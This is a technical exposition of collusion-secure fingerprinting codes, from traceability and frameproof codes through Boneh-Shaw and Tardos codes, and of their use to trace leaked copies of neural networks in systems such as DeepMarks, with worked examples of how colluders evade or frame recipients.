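*Fingerprinting Codes and Separating Hash Families* (Rochanakul, 2013) gives short proofs that each guarantee implies the next weaker one. In a traceability code, the holder of the codeword nearest to a given word belongs to every coalition that could have made that word, so those coalitions share a member. Whenever all the coalitions that could have made a word share a member, no two of them can be separate. If two separate coalitions can never make the same word, a coalition cannot make an outsider's codeword, because the outsider alone counts as a second coalition that can make it.

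The code in the third row gives A, B and C each a unique first symbol, followed by their codeword from the first section written twice. If colluders can only use their own symbols, the first symbol of a leaked copy always identifies one of them. But A and B can make 1 0111 0111, which differs from A's codeword in two positions, B's in three and C's in only one, so a distributor who looked for the nearest codeword would accuse C.

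### Larger alphabets and erased marks

The majority proof works because three recipients who each hold one bit cannot all hold different values. With three or more symbols they can, so there may be no majority. A larger alphabet makes it possible to identify a culprit with certainty, as long as colluders can use only their own symbols (the narrow version of the marking assumption).

For example, a distributor could give each recipient a different polynomial of degree at most one, with arithmetic modulo 7, and evaluate it at five points. This gives 49 codewords of five symbols each, and a classifier with ten labels could carry one codeword as its labels on five trigger inputs. Any two codewords agree in at most one position. If two recipients collude, one of them supplied at least three of the five symbols in the leaked word. Any other recipient's codeword agrees with each colluder's in at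 most one position, so it agrees with the leaked word in at most two. The codeword nearest to the leaked word therefore belongs to a colluder.

The same argument gives a general condition, which Rochanakul traces to Chor, Fiat and Naor's work on traceability codes. A code of length ℓ is a c-traceability code if any two codewords agree in fewer than ℓ/c² positions. For a frameproof code, agreement in fewer than ℓ/c positions is enough. The previous section's polynomial code used eleven positions and eleven symbols to protect 1,331 recipients from framing by five colluders. Tracing one of five colluders among 1,369 recipients by this method takes 26 positions and 37 symbols.

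The alphabet must also have more symbols than the coalition has members. If there are only c symbols, then among any c + 1 recipients, at least two hold the same symbol in each position. These shared symbols, one from each position, form a word. Any c of the recipients include at least one of the two in each position, so every such group can make the word, but no recipient belongs to all the groups. With ten labels, certain identification is therefore impossible against coalitions of ten. Barg and colleagues note that once the alphabet is larger than the coalition, there are codes in which the number of recipients grows exponentially with the length.

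All of this depends on colluders being unable to erase marks. In the code with a unique first symbol, A and B could otherwise blank out that symbol and leak ? 0111 0111, which matches C's codeword in every position the distributor can still read. If they could write any symbol, they could put a 3 there and produce C's complete codeword.

The majority proof also works for every alphabet if colluders can erase marks. For any three recipients, the majority word has the symbol that at least two of them share at each position, or a blank where all three differ. Any two of the three can make this word, because their copies differ wherever it has a blank. If colluders cannot erase marks but can write symbols that none of them holds, they can use one fixed symbol instead of the blank. Panoui concludes that, under the wide version, the only codes with the identifiable parent property or traceability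 are trivial ones, which have too few recipients for the argument to apply.

With binary marks, erasing marks does not help two separate groups make the same word. A group that can blank out a mark could write a 0 there instead, so if two groups can both make a word with blanks, they can also both make that word with 0s in place of the blanks.

Chor, Fiat and Naor designed traceability codes for pay television, where the narrow version is plausible. The broadcaster splits the key to a programme into parts and encrypts each part under several different keys. Every subscriber's decoder holds one of these keys for each part. Colluders who build a pirate decoder can choose among the keys they have, but they cannot invent a working key, and if they leave out the key for a part, the decoder cannot recover that part. Even here, Billet and Phan consider pirates who drop some keys to hide their identity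 and accept a decoder that sometimes fails, in *Efficient Traitor Tracing from Collusion Secure Codes*. A neural network can give a wrong answer to a trigger and otherwise work well, so colluders who merge copies have no comparable reason to preserve one of their own labels.

### How many marks a secure frameproof code needs

Binary secure frameproof codes avoid the problem of erased marks, but their length grows quickly with the size of the coalition. Ten recipients can split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Each position can separate the groups in only one of these splits, since the five who hold a 0 there must be one group and the five who hold a 1 the other. A code for ten or more recipients that is secure against coalitions of five therefore needs at least 126 marks. By the same count, a code for twenty or more recipients that is secure against coalitions of ten needs at least 92,378.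 The length of the frameproof codes in the previous section grows only about as fast as the square of the coalition size.

For coalitions of three and six recipients, the minimum is ten marks. Rochanakul quotes a code from Staddon and colleagues that has exactly this length:

| Recipient | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1111111111 |
| 2 | 1111000000 |
| 3 | 1000111000 |
| 4 | 0100100110 |
| 5 | 0010010101 |
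| 6 | 0001001011 |

The first position separates recipients 1, 2 and 3 from recipients 4, 5 and 6. The second separates 1, 2 and 4 from 3, 5 and 6, and so on through all ten ways to divide six recipients into two groups of three.

For larger numbers of recipients, Barg and colleagues prove that suitable codes exist by choosing codewords at random and discarding those that cause failures. A random position separates two given pairs with probability 1/8, but two given groups of five with probability only 1/512. Applied to 1,000 recipients, their argument gives a length of 157 bits against pairs and about 28,200 bits against coalitions of five. The argument shows only that these lengths are sufficient, so shorter codes may exist. By comparison, the polynomial code in the previous section prevented framing by five colluders with 121 bits, and ZK-Trace hides its marks in 4,800 parameters, far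 fewer than the 28,200 marks required here.

Larger alphabets shorten these codes too, if colluders can use only their own symbols. Rochanakul cites Bazrafshan and van Trung's proof that a c-secure frameproof code of length ℓ over q symbols has at most (2c − 1) × q<sup>⌈ℓ/(2c−1)⌉</sup> codewords. With eleven symbols, eleven positions and five colluders, such a code can serve at most 1,089 recipients, compared with 1,331 for a frameproof code.

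### What an accused recipient can conclude

Suppose the distributor uses the six-recipient code and finds a leaked copy marked 1111111000. This is the majority word of recipients 1, 2 and 3, so any two of them could have made it. If at most three people colluded, the real coalition must share a member with each of those three pairs, so it includes at least two of recipients 1, 2 and 3. However, the distributor can't prove that any particular one of them colluded. The distributor also can't rule out recipients 4, 5 and 6, because one of them could have joined the other two colluders without leaving any trace in the marks.

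The guarantee applies to groups. If the real coalition had at most c members, no wholly innocent group of at most c recipients could have made the same copy. So when the distributor finds a group of that size that could have made it, at least one member is guilty. With c = 5, such a group could include four innocent organisations, and cancelling all five licences would punish them too. Barg and colleagues observe that accusing a random member of such a group is right with probability at least 1/c, which is only one in five here.

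The secure frameproof property gives an accused recipient only a limited defence. Showing that a group could not have made the copy alone does not clear its members, because they may have colluded with other people. An individual recipient is cleared only if they belong to no coalition of at most c recipients that could have made the copy.

A reading error can also reverse the result. In the six-recipient code, only the first position separates recipients 1, 2 and 3 from recipients 4, 5 and 6. If the first three leak a copy they made together and the distributor misreads its first mark as 0, the distributor will wrongly conclude that the three innocent recipients could have made it together and that the first three could not.

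## Randomised tracing codes and the chance of accusing an innocent recipient

A tracing code avoids the majority-word problem because the distributor draws the codebook at random and keeps it secret, so colluders see only their own codewords. In return, the distributor accepts a small, known chance ε of accusing an innocent recipient or of accusing nobody.

The distributor needs many possible codebooks. When the codebook is public, three colluders can defeat any accusation rule with probability at least 2/5, by the majority argument. If the distributor picks one of K codebooks, the colluders can guess the most likely one and attack as if it were public, succeeding with probability at least 2/(5K). An error probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires at least 400 codebooks. Barg and colleagues conclude that the number of codebooks must grow exponentially with the length of the codewords if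 the error is to fall exponentially with that length.

### The staircase code of Boneh and Shaw

Boneh and Shaw's tracing code has a staircase pattern. For four recipients, it has three blocks of positions, and each recipient's mark stays the same within a block.

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| 2 | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| 3 | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
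| 4 | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

For n recipients and an error of ε, Boneh and Shaw make each block 2n² ln(2n/ε) positions long. With n = 4 and ε = 0.001, that is about 288 positions per block and 864 in all. The distributor shuffles the positions into a secret order, which is the same for every recipient, before hiding the marks.

Suppose that recipients 1, 2 and 4 collude. Their marks are 1, 1 and 0 in every position of blocks 2 and 3. They can find the 576 positions with this pattern, but they would need recipient 3's copy to tell which positions belong to which block. The same is true for any recipient s between the first and the last. Everyone before s has 1s in both block s − 1 and block s, and everyone after s has 0s in both. A coalition without recipient s therefore cannot tell the two blocks apart, and any 1s it writes there will be split about equally between them.

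When a copy leaks, the distributor undoes the shuffle, counts the 1s in each block and applies these rules:

- Accuse recipient 1 if block 1 contains any 1s.
- Accuse recipient 4 if block 3 contains any 0s.
- Accuse recipient s, for s = 2 or 3, if block s − 1 contains fewer than k/2 − √((k/2) ln(2n/ε)) 1s, where k is the number of 1s in blocks s − 1 and s together.

If recipients 1, 2 and 4 write 1s in half of their 576 positions, k is 288 and an even split would put 144 of those 1s in block 2. The distributor accuses recipient 3 only if block 2 has 108 or fewer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for random samples, the chance of this is at most ε/(2n), or 1 in 8,000. The rule's margin makes this bound hold for every k.

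The rules also guarantee that the distributor accuses somebody. Recipient 1 escapes accusation only if block 1 has no 1s. In that case, recipient 2 escapes only if block 2 has at most 17. Recipient 4 escapes only if all 288 positions in block 3 are 1s, but then the jump from 17 or fewer to 288 leads the distributor to accuse recipient 3. The formula makes the blocks longer than necessary here. With four recipients, the same argument works with 53 positions per block, or 159 bits in total.

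Only the marking assumption protects recipients 1 and 4 from false accusation. If recipient 1 is innocent, all the colluders have 0s in block 1 and, under that assumption, cannot put a 1 there. But the distributor will accuse recipient 1 if even one mark in that block is misread as a 1. If 1 per cent of marks are misread, the chance of at least one stray 1 among the block's 288 marks is about 94 per cent. Recipient 4 runs the same risk from a stray 0 in block 3. At the error rates that Karim and colleagues found in averaged copies, the distributor would almost certainly accuse both recipients, whoever leaked the copy.

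Recipients 2 and 3 are much safer. Reading errors that affect both neighbouring blocks equally do not distort the comparison between them. Even colluders who could change shared marks would not know which of the two blocks they were changing. The secret order therefore protects these two recipients even if the marking assumption fails. The distributor could protect recipients 1 and 4 in the same way by adding one block where everyone has a 0 and another where everyone has a 1. To a coalition without recipient 1, block 1 would look like the all-0 block, so the distributor could compare the counts in the two blocks instead of accusing recipient 1 because of a single 1.

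The staircase soon becomes impractical, because the number of blocks and the length of each block both grow with the number of recipients. For 100 recipients and the same error, the formula gives a length of about 24 million bits. Boneh and Shaw shortened the code by composition, as they had done for frameproof codes. Each recipient gets a random word over a small alphabet, and each symbol of that word is encoded as a small staircase codeword. The distributor traces one symbol from each staircase and accuses the recipient whose word matches these symbols in the most positions. Protecting against three colluders among 100 recipients still takes several hundred thousand bits.

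*Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, by Peikert, shelat and Smith, proves that the staircase itself cannot be shortened by more than a constant factor. It considers c + 1 recipients, any c of whom might have colluded. The colluders write 1s with a probability that rises slightly from each block to the next. If the blocks are too short, chance variation hides these small steps, and each of the c + 1 possible coalitions can produce the same words often enough to push the error above ε. Each recipient is missing from one of those coalitions, so the distributor cannot safely accuse anyone. The paper uses a similar attack on arbitrary codes to show that, when ε is small enough, the length of any tracing code must grow at least as fast as c² log(1/(cε)).

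### Tardos codes

In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, Tardos (2003) found codes with length proportional to c² log(n/ε), roughly the square root of the length of Boneh and Shaw's composed codes. Tardos also proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor at reasonable error probabilities.

In a Tardos code, the distributor draws a secret bias p between 0 and 1 for each position, then gives each recipient a 1 there with probability p and a 0 otherwise. One way to draw p is to pick a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees and square its sine, which makes values near 0 and 1 the most common. The distributor leaves out the most extreme values because a single mark would count too heavily there.

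These lopsided biases leave colluders with more marks that they cannot change. Five colluders agree in more than 40 per cent of positions, compared with about 6 per cent if the distributor tosses a fair coin for every mark. But the biases also make innocent recipients resemble the leaked copy. Two unrelated codewords agree in about three-quarters of their positions, so a simple count of matches is little help in identifying the guilty.

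The distributor therefore scores each match by how surprising it is. The scores below are for a position with p = 0.1, where about one recipient in ten has a 1.

| Recipient's mark | Leaked copy has 1 | Leaked copy has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −3 |
| 0 | −1/3 | +1/3 |

A recipient with a 1 scores √((1−p)/p) if the leaked copy also has a 1, and minus that amount if it has a 0. A recipient with a 0 scores √(p/(1−p)) for a match and minus that amount for a mismatch. The distributor adds up each recipient's scores over all positions and accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold Z.

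Tardos originally scored only the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. Škorić and colleagues introduced the symmetric version described here, which also scores the 0s. According to *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, this change cuts the necessary code length to a quarter for large coalitions.

### Why an innocent recipient's score stays near zero

Take a position with bias p where the leaked copy has a 1. An innocent recipient has a 1 there with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average score is

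p × √((1−p)/p) − (1−p) × √(p/(1−p)) = √(p(1−p)) − √(p(1−p)) = 0.

Because the mean is 0, the variance is the average of the squared score:

p × (1−p)/p + (1−p) × p/(1−p) = (1−p) + p = 1.

If the leaked copy has a 0, the scores change sign, but their mean and variance stay the same. Over ℓ positions, an innocent recipient's total therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation √ℓ.

This calculation does not use the marking assumption. An innocent recipient's total would still average 0 if the leaked word consisted entirely of 1s, or contained altered shared marks and any number of reading errors. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) explains that because the colluders never see the innocent recipient's codeword, we can treat the leaked word as fixed and imagine that the distributor draws the innocent codeword afterwards. The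 paper notes that the coalition can even be larger than the code was designed for. If 99 of 100 recipients collude, all 99 may escape accusation, but their chance of framing the last recipient is still small.

The proof requires that, once the biases are fixed, the leaked word is independent of the innocent recipient's codeword. Without fixing the biases, the two are usually related. If all the colluders have a 1 at some position, the bias there is probably high, so an innocent recipient probably has a 1 there too. The scores already allow for this relationship. Colluders who learned all the biases could escape more easily, but they would be no better at framing an innocent recipient.

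A mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √ℓ do not by themselves make a very high total sufficiently unlikely, because a few rare marks can contribute a lot. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* handles this by limiting the biases and then bounding the average of e<sup>αS</sup>, where S is the innocent recipient's total and α is a small positive number. With three colluders, the biases run from about 0.012 to 0.988, so no mark scores more than about 9. The average of e<sup>αS</sup> is then at most e<sup>rα²ℓ</sup>, where r is a constant, and it follows that

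P(S > Z) ≤ e<sup>−αZ + rα²ℓ</sup>.

For 100 recipients and ε = 0.001, the proof uses 2,465 marks, a threshold of about 278, α = 0.073 and r = 0.67. The exponent is about −11.5, so the chance of accusing any given innocent recipient is at most 1 in 100,000. Over all 100 recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient is at most 1 in 1,000. Karim and colleagues use the same independence condition to bound false accusations for any pattern of bits recovered from a network.

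### How colluders give themselves away

The marking assumption is needed to show that the colluders' scores are high. Write the leaked mark as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, and let g(p) be its average value at positions with bias p. For any fixed way of combining the colluders' marks, their combined score at such a position averages √(p(1−p)) × g′(p), where g′(p) is the slope of g. If we ignore the excluded extreme values, the distributor draws p with density 1/(π√(p(1−p))). The square roots cancel, and the average over all biases is

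(1/π) × (g(1) − g(0)).

At p = 1, every colluder has a 1, and the marking assumption forces the coalition to leave it unchanged, so g(1) = 1. For the same reason, g(0) = −1. The colluders' combined score therefore averages 2/π, or about 0.64, per position. This average is the same whether they follow the majority, follow the minority or copy a single member throughout. These choices only affect how the score is divided among them.

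With c colluders, the average colluder's total is about 2ℓ/(πc). If innocent totals follow a bell curve, a threshold of √(2ℓ ln(n/ε)) keeps the chance of accusing anyone innocent below ε. Setting the two expressions equal gives

ℓ = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε).

For three colluders, 100 recipients and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 511 bits, with a threshold of about 109. An innocent recipient's total has a standard deviation of about 23, so it would have to be almost five standard deviations above its mean to reach the threshold.

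The estimate becomes exact only for very large coalitions. The average colluder only just reaches the threshold at 511 bits, so a distributor who wants a guarantee for three colluders needs a longer code. The table gives the code length for the same example under several published results.

| Result | Length | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original construction | 100c² ln(n/ε) | 10,360 |
| Symmetric scores, proved for every c from 2 upwards | 23.79c² ln(n/ε) | 2,465 |
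| Symmetric scores, estimate for large c | (π²/2)c² ln(n/ε) | 511 |
| Lower limit for any binary code, for large c | (2 ln 2)c² ln(n/ε) | 144 |

The 2,465-bit code has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing every colluder. A distributor may not need a chance this low, since even a moderate chance of being caught can deter a leaker. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* gives an example with a million recipients, where the distributor accepts a 1 in 2 chance of missing every colluder but allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent. The constant then falls to 10.89, and protection against three colluders takes about 2,030 bits.

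The distributor can also use fewer marks by doing more computation. Amiri (2010), in *Fingerprinting Codes*, describes a family of codes in which the distributor tests groups of recipients together. Testing larger groups permits shorter codewords, but with n recipients and groups of k, the time needed grows roughly as n<sup>k</sup>. The number of groups of three rises from 161,700 with 100 recipients to about 170 million billion with a million.

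### Framing a recipient whose codeword is known

The protection for innocent recipients fails if the coalition has learned the victim's codeword. Suppose three colluders have obtained a fourth recipient's codeword, and the distributor uses the 511-bit code with a threshold of 109. The colluders write the victim's mark wherever their copies differ and leave their shared marks unchanged, so they never break the marking assumption.

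The result is a word that all four recipients could have made together. Their combined score therefore averages 2/π per position, or about 325 in total. The victim receives half of this, about 163, and each colluder receives about 54. On the bell-curve approximation, the distributor would accuse the victim more than 99 times in 100 and any of the colluders about 2 times in 100. Colluders who knew only two-thirds of the victim's codeword would still succeed in framing the victim about half the time.

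A Tardos code therefore protects innocent recipients despite reading errors, but only while their codewords remain secret. The frameproof codes protect them even if the codebook is public, but not if there are a few reading errors.

Even if the codebook never leaks, colluders could learn a codeword from a stolen copy of the victim's model. Proving an accusation in public is also dangerous because it shows the accused recipient's codeword to other recipients, who can then frame that recipient with any later copy that uses it. Publishing the scores is risky too, because anyone who can submit their own words and see an innocent recipient's scores can work out that recipient's marks.

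The distributor knows every codeword, so the mathematics does not protect recipients against a dishonest distributor. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their server holds every issued copy and that their scheme cannot distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the recipient. The server commits to the registry in advance, so it cannot substitute another codeword after the leak, but it could still leak the recipient's actual copy.

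Federated learning creates a further risk. If recipients train their marked copies and send back the updated weights, traces of one recipient's marks may enter the shared model and reach everyone else in the next round. A leaked copy could then depend on an innocent recipient's codeword even though nobody had read that codeword. In ZK-Trace, the server keeps the tracing marks out of the shared model during training and adds them only to the copies it issues.

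### When shared marks change

Reading errors still make colluders harder to catch. A flipped mark reverses the sign of every recipient's score at that position. If a fraction q of marks flip at random, the colluders' average score shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q, while the spread of innocent scores stays the same. The distributor then needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many marks. With 15 per cent of marks flipped, the estimate of 511 bits rises to about 1,040.

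Colluders who can choose which shared marks to change do more damage. They could, for example, ignore their own copies and toss a fair coin for every position. The leaked marks would then not depend on the bias, and the colluders' expected score would be zero. This changes half of the marks they share, but a large coalition shares relatively few. Twenty colluders agree in at most about a quarter of the positions of an ordinary Tardos code, so they would need to change only about one mark in eight of the whole codeword. For any fixed fraction of changed marks, however small, a large enough coalition can escape in this way.

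Boneh and Shaw left open how to trace colluders who can damage some of their shared marks. *Robust fingerprinting codes* (Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery, 2010) gave a nearly optimal construction for a milder version of the problem, in which colluders can erase marks but not flip them. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) points out that the distributor can see which marks are missing. The distributor can therefore leave erased marks out of the score, whereas a flipped mark counts against the correct accusation.

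Bun and colleagues designed a code for flipped marks as well. The distributor mixes in many decoy positions, where every recipient has a 0 or every recipient has a 1. A coalition cannot tell these decoys from ordinary positions where its members happen to agree. If it alters many of the ordinary shared marks, it will also alter so many decoys that it exceeds its limit on total changes. Most of the changes therefore fall on decoys, which do not affect anyone's score, and the ordinary positions still reveal the colluders.

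The resulting code tolerates changes to one shared mark in 75, counted as a fraction of the whole codeword. Steinke and Ullman later extended the method to any fraction β below one half. This is as far as any code can go, because colluders who can change half of the marks can replace the codeword with coin tosses. The length grows in proportion to

c² ln(1/δ) / (½ − β)⁴,

where δ is the allowed chance of accusing any given innocent recipient.

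The constants hidden in this formula are very large. For three colluders among 100 recipients, with a total false-accusation chance of 0.001 and 15 per cent of marks altered, the parameters in the proof give about 205 million bits, more than four-fifths of them decoys. Steinke and Ullman had little reason to reduce the constants, because they wanted the code to prove limits on how many questions an algorithm can answer reliably from one set of data.

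Part of the code's length is also needed for a stronger form of tracing. In Steinke and Ullman's setting, the distributor releases content in stages, like the episodes of a television series, and pirated copies appear before the next stage. The distributor stops sending new episodes to each colluder as soon as it identifies them. The remaining colluders must then rely on their own copies, which exposes them, until the distributor has found the whole coalition. With a single release, the distributor can count on finding only one colluder. A server in federated learning also issues new copies every round, so it could in principle trace colluders this way if it found their leaks during training.

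Merged neural networks have errors in far more than one mark in 75, and the code length they need depends heavily on how those errors arise. If averaging flips marks at random, about a thousand marks may be enough for three colluders. If the colluders can choose which shared marks to flip, the length Steinke and Ullman proved is far longer than the parameters used in ZK-Trace could carry.

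## DeepMarks: combinatorial codes written into network weights

The codes described so far must withstand colluders who can set each disputed mark as they like. People who average neural networks have much less control, because a single operation settles all the disputed marks at once. DeepMarks, an early system for giving each recipient of a network a collusion-resistant codeword, makes use of this limit. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) gave 31 recipients 31-bit codewords and reported that the distributor could name every member of any coalition of up to five. A Tardos code, which allows colluders any choice at the disputed marks, needs hundreds of bits to catch one of three colluders.

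### Writing and reading the marks

In DeepMarks, the distributor starts with a trained image classifier and chooses a *convolutional* layer, which slides small filters across the picture, to carry the marks. The distributor averages the layer's filters into one and lists the resulting weights as a vector w. Filters can be reordered without changing what the network does, but because of the averaging, a recipient can't disturb the marks this way.

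A secret random matrix X turns w into v numbers, where v is the number of marks. The distributor also draws v secret directions u<sub>1</sub>, …, u<sub>v</sub>, one for each mark, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If a recipient's marks are b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>v</sub>, with +1 standing for a 1 and −1 for a 0, the target for that recipient's copy is

f = b<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>v</sub>u<sub>v</sub>.

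The distributor then trains the copy a little more to minimise

L<sub>0</sub> + γ × MSE(f − Xw).

Here L<sub>0</sub> is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, MSE is the mean squared difference between the target and Xw, and γ sets how much the marks count. In the 2019 conference version of *DeepMarks*, Chen, Rouhani and colleagues stopped this training when every mark in the copy could be read correctly.

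To read a mark from a suspect copy, the distributor computes Xw and takes its component along that mark's direction. If training hit the target exactly, the result is +1 or −1. DeepMarks counts a reading above 0.85 as a 1 and anything else as a 0. Marking did not reduce accuracy in the tests. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, scored 91.85 per cent before marking and 92.03 per cent afterwards.

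The 2018 description places the marks in the first convolutional layer, which is hard to reconcile with these results. In the other test network, which classifies handwritten digits, that layer takes greyscale input and has three-by-three-pixel filters, so the averaged filter has only nine weights. Nine weights cannot in general meet 31 separate targets, so the experiments presumably used a larger layer or averaged the weights differently.

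### How averaging becomes a logical AND

Every step from the weights to a reading is linear, so averaging the copies averages their readings. If m of K colluders hold a 0 at some position, the reading there is

1 − 2m/K.

For two colluders, this gives 1 where both hold a 1, −1 where both hold a 0, and 0 where they differ. Only the first exceeds 0.85, so the merged copy shows a 1 only where every colluder has one, which is the logical AND of their codewords. The same holds for five colluders, since a single 0 among them lowers the reading to 0.6.

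If one of fourteen colluders has a 0 and the rest have 1s, the reading is about 0.857, which counts as a 1, so the AND rule fails. Trappe, Wu and Liu warned of this in *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, when they proposed the method for images and other media.

Averaging therefore satisfies the marking assumption here. An error at a shared mark must come from a copy that already had an error, or from something the colluders did besides averaging.

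The high threshold makes a 1 more likely to be misread as a 0 than the reverse. With five colluders, a 1 they all share becomes a 0 if its reading drops by 0.15, while a mark where only four of them have a 1 must rise by more than 0.25 to be read as a 1. Under the accusation rule described below, lost 1s are the errors that endanger innocent recipients.

A fixed threshold also lets a single recipient erase the whole codeword. Both test networks use units that pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with 0. In a plain network of this kind, the recipient can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 0.8 and the next layer's weights by 1.25 without changing any output. But every reading of 1 in the first of those layers drops to 0.8, so all the marks count as 0. A distributor who expected this could rescale the readings before applying the threshold.

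### Codes from block designs

*Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* (2003) introduced *anti-collusion codes*, in which no two groups of up to c recipients have the same AND of their codewords. It built them from *balanced incomplete block designs*, which arrange v points into blocks of k points each so that every pair of points appears together in the same number of blocks. DeepMarks uses designs in which that number is one.

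Each point corresponds to a mark and each block to a recipient, whose codeword has 0s at the block's points and 1s everywhere else. The code can serve at most v(v−1)/(k(k−1)) recipients, one for each block.

Two blocks share at most one point, because two shared points would appear together twice. Against any k − 1 colluders, every outsider therefore has at least one protecting position, as in the affine-plane code described earlier. In this code, the outsider has a 0 at that position and all the colluders have a 1.

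The accusation rule that Trappe and colleagues proposed initially treats every recipient as a suspect, then clears anyone whose codeword has a 0 at any position where the leaked word has a 1. If the leaked word is an exact AND of up to k − 1 codewords, the remaining suspects are precisely the colluders.

Innocent recipients are safe whenever every 1 shared by all the colluders still reads as a 1. If the colluders weight their copies unevenly or combine them in some other way, the distributor may miss some of them, but the rule still clears every innocent recipient.

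Cheng and Miao, in *On Anti-Collusion Codes and Detection Algorithms for Multimedia Fingerprinting*, showed that distinct ANDs are not enough for this rule to work. In their seven-bit example, every pair has a different AND, yet the rule leaves four suspects when one particular pair colludes. A distributor can still find that pair by trying every group, but this quickly becomes slow as coalitions grow. Block designs avoid the problem because no outsider's 0s lie entirely within those of k − 1 colluders.

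These codes are long when there are many recipients, however. To handle five colluders, blocks need six points, and n recipients need about √(30n) marks, or roughly 5,500 for a million recipients. The polynomial code described earlier serves more than six million recipients with 483 bits. The same accusation rule works with that code after the distributor swaps its 0s and 1s, because five colluders together share at most 20 of an outsider's 21 zeros.

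Even the 31-bit code in DeepMarks is no shorter than a code that gives each of the 31 recipients a single 0 in a different position. Its advantage at this size is that it tolerates some errors. In the single-0 code, misreading one 1 as a 0 implicates an innocent recipient. In the block design, an innocent recipient shares at most two of their six 0s with a pair of colluders, so the distributor would have to misread at least four other marks to implicate that recipient.

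Cheng and Miao also found that frameproof codes are more useful against averaging than against colluders who choose marks freely. With a second threshold near −1, the distributor can tell where all the colluders hold a 0, where they all hold a 1, and where they differ. This reveals their feasible set, and in a c-frameproof code the only codewords in that set are their own. In one of their examples, four recipients have the three-bit words 110, 101, 011 and 000. If the first two average their copies, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which means that both hold a 1 in the first position and that they differ in the other two. No other recipient has a 1 in the first position.

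More recent work has looked for shorter codes on the same premise. *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2025) first fixes a tracing algorithm that must return the exact coalition from the output of an averaging attack, then looks for codes that suit it. This gives significantly higher rates.

### Worked illustration: seven recipients and one lost mark

The smallest design in the DeepMarks papers has seven points and seven blocks of three points each. The table corrects an error in the papers, which print one of recipient 4's marks as a 1 where the design requires a 0.

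| Recipient | Codeword | Positions of the 0s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 0101101 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 0111010 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 4 | 1001011 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 1011100 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 1100110 | 3, 4, 7 |
| 7 | 1110001 | 4, 5, 6 |

Suppose recipients 6 and 7 average their copies. The result is 1100000, with five 0s. The 1 in the first position clears recipients 1, 2 and 3, and the 1 in the second clears 4 and 5, which leaves only the two colluders.

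Now suppose the distributor misreads the first mark as 0 and gets 0100000. The remaining 1 still clears recipients 1, 4 and 5, but nothing clears recipients 2 and 3. The rule accuses four people, and two of them are innocent.

Recipients 2, 6 and 7 could also have produced 0100000 by averaging their three copies, with no reading error. The rule would then accuse recipient 3 as well. The code is only guaranteed to identify up to two colluders, but the distributor cannot tell from the word whether a third took part. In 28 of the 35 possible groups of three, the codewords have no 0 in common, and averaging the copies implicates one innocent recipient. The other seven groups produce a word of seven 0s, which implicates everybody.

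The outcome also depends on what the distributor does with a word that fits no pair. DeepMarks looks for groups whose AND equals the leaked word. For 0100000, the smallest such groups are the four groups of three among recipients 2, 3, 6 and 7. If recipients 6 and 7 were the only colluders, each of these groups would contain someone innocent. Cheng and Miao describe a more cautious rule, under which the distributor reports that the coalition is too large if there are more than c suspects. With c = 2, the distributor would accuse nobody here.

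The cautious rule does not help if the errors produce another pair's word. Suppose recipient 6 acts alone in leaking a copy and the distributor misreads marks 5 and 6 as 0s. The word is again 1100000, so the distributor accuses recipient 7 along with the real leaker.

Such mistakes would be common in a code this small at the error rates of 11 to 14 per cent that Karim and colleagues measured at shared marks. If errors occur independently at each mark, a pair's word would lose at least one of its two 1s in 21 to 26 per cent of leaks.

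### What the DeepMarks experiments tested

For their main test, Chen and colleagues used the design with 31 points and blocks of six, which should identify up to five colluders. They drew 10,000 random coalitions of each size from the 31 recipients. For coalitions of up to five, the distributor identified every colluder and accused no innocent recipient. These results held after further training, and after the researchers zeroed up to 99 per cent of the marked layer's weights.

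Detection fell as coalitions grew and eventually settled at 19.35 per cent, or 6/31, the share of colluders that a distributor would catch by accusing six recipients at random. In a large enough coalition, at least one member has a 0 at each position, so the coalition's word is all 0s and contains no information about who made it. The smallest groups that can produce that word have six members, and every recipient belongs to 6 of the 31 such groups. When several groups matched a word, Chen and colleagues averaged the results over them. If they counted only the smallest groups, an innocent recipient was as likely to be accused as a guilty one.

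The perfect scores up to five colluders mainly confirm the theorem about block designs. If the fingerprint in every copy is read correctly, averaging cannot introduce an error at a shared mark, and the codebook determines the result. Chen and colleagues attribute the nearly identical results on their two networks to correct reading and the properties of the code.

DeepMarks also tests a simpler scheme, and the results show that the readings were not exact. Each of 30 recipients was assigned a separate direction, with an intended reading of 1 along it and 0 along the others. When three recipients colluded, the distributor correctly identified them. When seven colluded, no threshold caught them all without also accusing someone innocent, and the threshold shown in the paper accused recipient 30, who was innocent. A colluder's reading should have been 1/7, or about 0.14, and an innocent recipient's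 0. These readings could overlap only if at least one was off by 0.07 or more, about half the error needed to lose a shared 1 in the main scheme.

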